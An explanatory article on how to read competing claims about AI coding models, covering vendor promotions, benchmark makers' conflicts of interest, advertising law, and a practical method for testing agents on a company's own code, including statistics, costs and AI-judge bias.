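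Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret is the usual defence against training for the test, but it may not always help. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers treat this result as an idea to test because it depends partly on the customer needs they wrote into the simulation.

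### Free months and higher limits

On 13 May 2026, OpenAI began offering businesses two free months of Codex if they signed up within 30 days. Less than an hour after its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the offer, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% until 13 July, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI and Anthropic are locked in a freebie war* (2026). The increase applied to Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans.

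Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) reports that the free months covered only developers who weren't already on one of OpenAI's business plans, so a company couldn't use them to cut its existing bill. OpenAI also built a migration tool into Codex that searches a computer for a Claude Code setup and copies what it can, including instruction files, custom skills and up to 30 days of session history. An AI assistant then helps with anything that doesn't transfer cleanly. The tool is a shrewd way to win customers who had put off switching because of the work.

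Anthropic was at risk of losing customers that week. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that it had given subscribers a separate monthly credit for using Claude in other companies' harnesses. Angry users replied that they were moving to Codex. OpenAI has also rewarded users for recruiting others. The Decoder's *OpenAI kicks off the AI price wars with flexible rate limit resets* describes a two-week offer in which some subscribers could invite up to three friends to try Codex. For each friend who sent a first message, the subscriber and the friend both got an extra reset of their usage limits.

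These offers benefit customers, but they are another reason not to judge the models by figures on switching. Usage limits also depend on how much computing power a company can spare. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80 times a year in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for ten. He linked the resulting shortage of computing power to the limits that had annoyed customers. One week before OpenAI's offer, Anthropic had arranged to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which may be why it was able to be generous.

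Both companies stand to gain more than coding-agent subscriptions. Tech Times argues that the agent a firm's engineers use influences which AI models the firm buys for everything else. A reputation for the best coding model can also help to sell shares. Anthropic is planning a share offering, and SpaceX filed confidentially for its own on 1 April, seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion. Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the deal with Anthropic gave SpaceX a famous AI customer to show investors. By 8 July, SpaceX had gone public and released Grok 4.5, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted as "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper than its competitors (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

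### What the testers sell

The organisations that run the best-known comparisons have customers to think about as well.

| Tester | Business interest | Safeguard or outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Datacurve (DeepSWE) | Sells coding data to AI companies | Published the tasks, the agents' records and its harness |
| Scale AI (SWE-Bench Pro) | Sells evaluation services to companies it ranks | Published the faults it found in its own benchmark |
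| Cognition (FrontierCode) | Sells the coding agent Devin | Artificial Analysis runs the tasks separately |
| Cursor (CursorBench) | Sells a coding tool and has joined SpaceX, which makes Grok | Anthropic has also quoted its scores |
| Arena | Has paying customers and tests models before release | Published rules on retired models and on matching test versions to released ones |
| Artificial Analysis | Has paying customers and sometimes gets early access | Publishes its methods, costs and refusal rates |

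A benchmark's maker can have a conflict of interest even if it has no stake in which model wins. Datacurve had no obvious reason to want GPT-5.5 to win its first ranking, but it had a strong reason to show that existing benchmarks were poor and that its own, DeepSWE, was better. In its audit, Datacurve reported that SWE-Bench Pro's graders wrongly accepted solutions 8.5% of the time and wrongly rejected them 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's graders. Other groups have since confirmed that SWE-Bench Pro had serious faults. DeepSWE's near-perfect figures deserve more doubt, because they come from the company that built it and rely on an AI judge's decisions.

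Datacurve has a strong safeguard because it published the full dataset, every agent's record and the harness. VentureBeat notes that this eases the concern about Datacurve's commercial interests, though the results still need independent reproduction. Kim, Conn and Shi all used the material for their own analyses without needing Datacurve's permission. The material also shows that the standard harness makes every model edit files through a command line instead of with the editing tools it learned to use in training, a weakness that a table of scores would not reveal.

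FrontierCode's tasks, by contrast, are private. Cognition competes with Claude Code and Codex and also recommends models to its own customers, so it is hard to say which seller, if any, it would want to favour. It has a clearer interest in praising FrontierCode, its own benchmark.

Cursor's position changed in the summer, when SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor while completing its purchase of the company. Peers, writing that week, called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary", although Axios already described it as acquired. A good CursorBench score for Grok should now count about as much as a company's test of its own model. A good score for Claude is more persuasive than before, because it helps a competitor of Cursor's owner.

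Scale AI and Arena may not want to upset customers by ranking their models low. Arena's commercial work also gives AI companies another chance to learn what its voters like. *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, a note from the investment-research firm Sacra, warns that companies have a growing incentive to tune unreleased models for Arena's votes, which could make the rankings a poorer guide to ordinary use.

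Testing organisations have proposed some common standards. Dave and colleagues cite the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when a tester should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Such rules would remove some reasons to distort a test, though they wouldn't make it more accurate.

### Reviewers and endorsements

Early access is worth money to anyone who publishes reviews, because interest is highest on launch day. The AI company decides who gets access next time, and reviewers know that a harsh verdict might exclude them, so the company never has to ask for praise. SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis both disclosed their early access, so readers can take this incentive into account.

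The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, expects people who endorse a product to disclose any connection with the seller that would affect how much weight the audience gives their opinion, unless the audience would already expect that connection. Its guides list money, free products and early access as examples. A paid video about Codex therefore needs a clear disclosure even if the presenter sincerely prefers Codex. A recommendation made in return for OpenAI's extra usage resets probably needs one too, because the person making it benefits if a friend signs up.

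Contracts can also prevent bad results from being published. Oracle, the database company, has long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing badly. If an AI company put a similar term in an early-access agreement, readers who saw no result would again be unable to tell whether the model had done badly or nobody had tested it. So the most useful thing a reviewer can disclose may be whether the company had any say over what they published.

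### Musk on Grok and Claude

Some statements are more convincing because the speaker seems to lose by making them. On 10 November 2026, Musk said his company's unreleased Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Companies rarely say a rival's product is better than their own just before a release.

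A rough calculation shows why the remark is useful evidence. Suppose Grok is as likely to be better than Claude as worse. Suppose also that Musk claims victory 98% of the time and admits defeat 2% of the time if Grok is better, and that those figures are 80% and 20% if it is worse. A claim of victory then raises the chance that Grok is better only from 50% to 55%, because he would probably have made it anyway. An admission of defeat raises the chance that Grok is worse from 50% to 91%.

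But the admission is weaker evidence if Musk also gained from making it, as he may well have. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to SpaceX's filing for its share offering, which Willison (2026) quoted in May. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but while it lasts, SpaceX benefits from Anthropic's success. *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Musk had also confirmed in October that a product called Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, so praise for Opus helps advertise a SpaceX product. If these interests would lead Musk to admit defeat 10% of the time even when Grok was better, the same admission would make it only 67% likely that Grok was worse.

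Musk's comments about Anthropic also became warmer as the business relationship grew. In September 2025, he had said that winning was never a possible outcome for the company. By July 2026, two months after the deal, he was calling it "obviously currently the leader in AI" (*'I was clearly wrong'*, 2026). He may have changed his mind because Anthropic had released much stronger models in the meantime, which is the reason he gave. We can't tell from the timing whether the money also mattered.

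Musk also predicted in November that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months. Admitting that one model is behind does little harm if it makes people more willing to believe a promise about the next. He had done much the same in September, when he rated Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5 and suggested that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable (凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI*, 2026). These forecasts serve his interests and deserve the usual scepticism, even when they follow a candid admission.

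A self-serving statement can still include good evidence. In August, Musk shared a post showing that Grok 4.6 at high effort had tied with Claude Opus 5 at max, at 59 points, on an Artificial Analysis index of agents' work (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026). He had an obvious motive for choosing that index, but the score came from someone else and readers could look it up. Nobody outside the company could check the comparison with Grok 4.8, because that model hadn't been released. The comparison is believable, since Opus 5.5 was already well ahead of Grok 4.7 on FrontierCode 2.0, but it doesn't help anyone choose between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

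### When "best" is a claim the law can test

American law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If a seller states or implies in an advertisement that tests support the claim, it must have such tests. The FTC can act against sellers who lack the required evidence, and competitors can sue under the federal Lanham Act. Neither the evidence requirement nor the Lanham Act covers puffery, the legal term for a boast so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it.

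Whether a slogan is puffery or a statement of fact depends on context. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that it was puffery on its own. But Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough, and the court accepted that these turned the slogan into a misleading statement of fact. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't proved that the slogan affected what customers bought.

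Anthropic's phrase "a new bar in coding" would probably count as puffery on its own. A score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 is a factual claim, since someone could run the test and get a different result. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the best model for software engineering is harder to classify. The wording is general, but it appears on the same page as a table of six coding scores, and Astra comes first in only three. A competitor could argue that, next to the table, "best" becomes a claim about test results that the scores don't support. OpenAI could reply that "best" covers many qualities and that it published the scores where Astra lost.

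In a 1992 case between the motor-oil makers Castrol and Quaker State, an appeals court held that a challenger can defeat a claim that cites tests by showing that the tests don't support it, without proving the claim false. Many of the problems that auditors find in benchmarks, such as unfair graders or unequal settings, could be relevant to such a challenge. European Union law is stricter about comparisons with a named competitor, which must be objective and concern features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. A company would find it hard to meet the requirement of verifiability with a private benchmark that only its own staff can run.

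The FTC applied the American rule to an AI company's accuracy figure in 2025, when it took action against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and that the developers had trained it mainly for academic writing. A company would face a similar objection if it tested a coding model on one narrow kind of task and advertised the result as general programming skill.

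Competitors have reasons not to bring such a case. Most make similar claims about their own models, so a lawsuit would invite the same scrutiny of their own tests. The disputed model would also probably be out of date before a court ruled.

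## Testing the models on your own work

A company can avoid most of these conflicts of interest by testing the models itself on its own code. If that code is private, the models are also unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Several companies have published such tests. Their results broadly agree with public rankings on which models are strong, but agree less on the order of the leaders. The companies also often found that a cheaper model did nearly as well.

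### Four tests on private code

The data company Databricks published its comparison on 8 July 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark* (2026). *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, explains how they built it. They took recent changes that Databricks engineers had written with little AI help, reworded each description to give the problem but not the solution, and hid the tests. They checked every task by hand and rewrote tests that were too strict. An attempt succeeded if it passed the hidden tests. They didn't use an AI judge because they had found that such judges reward "sounding right over being right".

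The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* reports that the agents fell into three tiers, with pass rates of 82% to 90%, 71% to 82% and 51% to 60%. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 were in the top tier. GLM cost $1.28 a task and Opus $1.94. Claude Sonnet 5 has a lower price per token than Opus but used 1.9 times as many tokens, so it cost more per task ($2.09). It passed fewer tasks than Opus (81% against 87%).

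Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were near the top of public rankings too, but the weaker models did much better on Databricks's tasks than on the harder public tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored zero on DeepSWE, passed more than half of them. Much of the company's daily work is evidently easier than a benchmark designed to separate frontier models. Databricks doesn't say how many tasks it used, so outsiders can't check its statement that GLM and Opus were statistically tied. The company also sells software for switching between companies' models, which gives it a reason to recommend using a mix of them.

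Meta's test, Harvest, uses 132 requests exactly as its developers typed them into a coding assistant. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) ran each of five models on these requests three times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 58.2%, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro within about a point of it. Two older Claude models scored clearly lower, one of them only 42.9%. Jha and colleagues sensibly advise reading these results as tiers. Every task comes from a single conversation that ended in merged code, so Harvest leaves out jobs the assistant couldn't do. At least half of the tasks also have only one test that the old code fails.

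Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. A typical request is 390 characters long, and a typical solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. In one task, a job reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded, and the agent must trace the fault to a build tool. The table, from Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), compares CursorBench with a public benchmark that Cursor ran in its own harness.

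| Model | CursorBench 3 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |
| Composer 2 (Cursor's own) | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 48.4 | 73.8 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 |

Without Composer 2, the two benchmarks rank the models in almost the same order, and only two neighbouring pairs swap places. Composer 2 is second on CursorBench but fifth on the public benchmark. It may be better at realistic work, but Cursor also trained it in the same harness and tracked its CursorBench results during training. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story, calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge", which is hard to accept when Cursor is ranking its own model.

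By November, the leading models also ranked differently on CursorBench and FrontierCode 2.0. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a copy of the version 4.0 results from 16 November, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 60.4% at $9.22 a task, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 60.0% at $32.79. On FrontierCode, Fable led Carbon by eight points. The 40 highest entries on CursorBench include no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6, so they don't show whether Fable 5.2 is better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

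Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a test that a smaller company could copy. Fullscript took 36 tasks from a service that interprets patients' lab results and gave zero to any patch that broke a clinical safety rule, even if the tests passed. In the first comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 22 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 21. In the second, which left out some add-on instructions, Opus solved 26 and Sonnet 24. The two models were much further apart on DeepSWE v1.1, where Opus had scored 59% and Sonnet 30%. Fullscript chose Sonnet as its default because it cost less than half as much. That was reasonable, although 36 tasks with one attempt each can't show that the two are equally good.

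Databricks and Fullscript also tried Pi, a minimal harness. Opus 4.8 cost Databricks about half as much in Pi as in Claude Code, with pass rates of 85% and 87%. Fullscript's Sonnet runs were about a third cheaper in Pi and solved 22 tasks instead of 18. Li and colleagues found that Claude did badly in Pi on Terminal-Bench, so the best harness for a company's own work may not be the one that does best on a public test.

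### Setting up a trial

A team starts by choosing tasks from recent work that isn't public. The mix should match the team's normal work. Fullscript, for example, sorted six months of changes by type and chose tasks in roughly the same proportions, with extra weight on risky work. It also included tasks with hidden traps, because every model could do much of the routine work. Each task needs tests that fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is applied.

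The team writes down what counts as success before running anything. On *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI software, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol passed almost the same share of individual tests, 78.8% and 78.6%, but completed 38.9% and 30.6% of the tasks. A team that saw both results first could choose the measure that favoured its preferred model. The definition of success should also cover missing results. An agent that runs out of time has normally failed, but if the team's own test machine crashes, the attempt should be repeated. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the number of missing results and rejecting any patch that edits the test files.

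Every agent then attempts every task from a fresh copy of the same code, in the harness and at the effort setting the team expects to use. The copy must not include the project's later history. Some scores in Databricks's early runs looked too good, and its engineers found that the merged solutions were still in the repository's history. It is also best to run the agents during the same days, because a company's service can change. *InfraDev* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol may have performed worse than usual during the paper's four days of testing.

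The people who would normally review the code decide whether they would merge each patch that passes the tests. They shouldn't know which agent wrote each patch, so someone has to remove product names and signatures and shuffle the order. Including some of the original human patches shows how strict the reviewers are. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this, and METR also paid reviewers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

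The team can usually afford three attempts per task, and can decide in advance that two acceptable patches out of three count as a success. It should record the cost and duration of every attempt, and the time people spend checking and repairing the code. Fullscript warns that harnesses count tokens differently, so the team should recalculate costs from one price list.

### An example with 60 tasks

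Suppose a team tests agents A and B on 60 tasks, with one attempt per task to keep the arithmetic simple. Both agents solve 25 of the tasks, only A solves another 14, only B solves another 6, and neither solves the remaining 15. A therefore solves 39 tasks (65%) and B solves 31 (52%), so A leads by 13 points.

A split of 14 to 6 is weaker evidence than it looks, with a p-value of about 0.12 on the exact two-sided McNemar test. With 120 tasks and the same proportions, the split would be 28 to 12 and the p-value about 0.017.

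A trial of 60 tasks can easily miss a real difference. If A has a 70% chance of winning each task on which the agents differ, and they differ on 20, the result will be significant at the usual 5% level only about 42% of the time. If they differ on 40, the chance is about 70%. The team should also decide the number of tasks beforehand, because adding tasks until the result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely.

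The team doesn't need a significant result to choose between A and B. If they cost the same and switching is easy, A is the better bet even at a p-value of 0.12. Stronger evidence is worth gathering if A is much more expensive, or if the team wants to tell others that A is better.

### What an accepted change costs

Suppose A costs $6 an attempt and B costs $2, and the reviewers accept every solution that passed. A model's cost per accepted change is the total price of its attempts, including failures, divided by the number of accepted changes. The last two rows also include the cost of having someone check each attempt.

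| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes, of 60 | 39 | 31 |
| Price of all attempts | $360 | $120 |
| Cost per accepted change, model only | $9.23 | $3.87 |
| With $5 of checking per attempt | $16.92 | $13.55 |
| With $20 of checking per attempt | $40.00 | $42.58 |

Agent B solves fewer tasks but costs less per accepted change, as long as checking each attempt costs less than $13.50, or nine minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour.

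Cost per accepted change still leaves out any cost of finishing failed tasks by hand. A costs $240 more than B and solves eight more tasks, so each extra solution costs $30. If a developer takes an hour, at $90, to finish a failed task, A is cheaper overall. If failed tasks can wait, B may be the better buy.

The range of real prices can be much wider. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested eight models on 21 web application tasks, three times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts for about $120, while GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in about 46 for 91 cents. Each success cost roughly $2 with Opus and 2 cents with Luna, and each of the 12 extra successes from Opus cost about $10. At a higher effort setting, Luna succeeded 89% of the time for $2.34, which removed most of the gap in success rate.

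A model with a lower price per token can cost more per passed task. Sonnet 5 has a lower token price than Opus 4.8, but Databricks's figures work out at $2.58 per passed task for Sonnet 5 and $2.23 for Opus 4.8.

### Letting an AI system judge

Reviewing hundreds of patches takes a long time, so a team may be tempted to leave it to an AI judge. Superconductor, which sells a service for such tests, used judges from three companies to score the models' work on its own code. Its *GPT-5.3 Codex vs Opus 4.6* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 0.70 at under $1 a task and Opus 4.6 about 0.61 at about $5. Using judges from several companies is a good precaution, because AI judges tend to favour their own family of models.

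Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether models favor answers from their own family, using four families of open-weight models and 194 general prompts. To separate favoritism from answer quality, they kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The order of the answers mattered even more, since the judge chose a different winner in 55% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. The models were old and the prompts were not specifically about coding, so the figures for current judges of code may be quite different.

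Hiding the models' names probably won't remove all of a judge's bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that it removed only about 8% of the bias in judgments of medical answers. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models stopped preferring their own work when they didn't know whose work they were judging, although labels such as "self" and "other" were enough to shift the scores. In that study, the models chose story constraints from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The results probably differ because judges respond to a familiar style as well as to names. Hiding names takes little effort and removes one of these two influences.

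More specific questions help too. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found relatively little bias on items that a judge could verify, such as whether an answer had followed an instruction. The safest approach is to use tests to check whether code works and have people decide whether to merge it. If a team needs an AI judge, it should choose one from a company with no model in the trial, show it each pair in both orders, and compare a sample of its decisions with a developer's.

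### Whether the trial is worth the money

The result of a trial may be out of date within weeks. The highest CursorBench 4.0 score in LLMReference's records was 51.8% on 10 September, 57.8% on 5 October and 60.4% on 11 November, each from a different model. Kryukov and Petrov added four models to their comparison four days after their first report. But the tasks and scripts stay useful for longer. Fullscript says it can now test a new model with one command and an afternoon of computing. The team still has to replace tasks occasionally, because its code changes and better models eventually solve all the old ones.

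Testing costs vary widely. Kryukov and Petrov paid $491 for 504 attempts, while Zencoder's *20k bug that changed evals* reports spending roughly $50,000 on one batch of private and public tests, including failed runs. In the 60-task example, three attempts per task with both agents would cost $1,440. If preparing the tasks and reviewing the results took 60 hours at $90 an hour, the total would be $6,840.

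Whether that is good value depends on how much work the agents will do. If failed tasks cost $90 each to finish by hand, choosing A over B saves $480 on 60 tasks, or $8 a task. A company with 1,000 tasks a month would save $8,000 monthly by switching from B to A, so the trial would pay for itself in under a month. A freelancer with 50 tasks a month would need about 17 months, and both agents would be obsolete by then. The freelancer would do better to try two well-ranked agents on a few recent jobs and choose on price and convenience unless one is clearly better.

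### When two models beat one

A team can also give each task to the cheap agent first and pass its failures to the expensive one. In the example, B would attempt all 60 tasks for $120, and A would attempt the 29 that B failed for $174. Together they would solve 45 tasks for $294, compared with 39 for $360 from A alone. If finishing a failed task by hand costs $90, the pair is cheaper overall than A alone as long as checking each of the 29 extra attempts costs less than about $21. A second try by B might produce some of the same gain, so the team should test that before paying for two products.

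You gain less by combining two equally strong agents. In Liu and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench Verified, the top two agents together solved only 18 more tasks than either did alone, and even the top ten together solved only 449 of the 500.

Choosing a model by the difficulty of the task avoids paying for two attempts. About 60% of the requests from Databricks engineers were of medium complexity, but the company had always defaulted to the most expensive models, so it decided to send more of the simpler work to small models. At Cursor, Nate Schmidt used Claude Fable 5 when he didn't know how to reach a solution and considered cheaper models good enough when he did. This works only if people can tell in advance which tasks are hard. If they often can't, it is safer to start with the cheap agent and give the expensive one only the tasks that fail their tests.

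A second model is also useful as a backup. When Fable 5 customers lost access for 19 days in June, teams that had already tested an alternative could keep working with little delay. Keeping a backup ready means maintaining a second set of instructions and checking another seller's data rules. That is a modest amount of work for a large company but may not be worth the effort for a small one.
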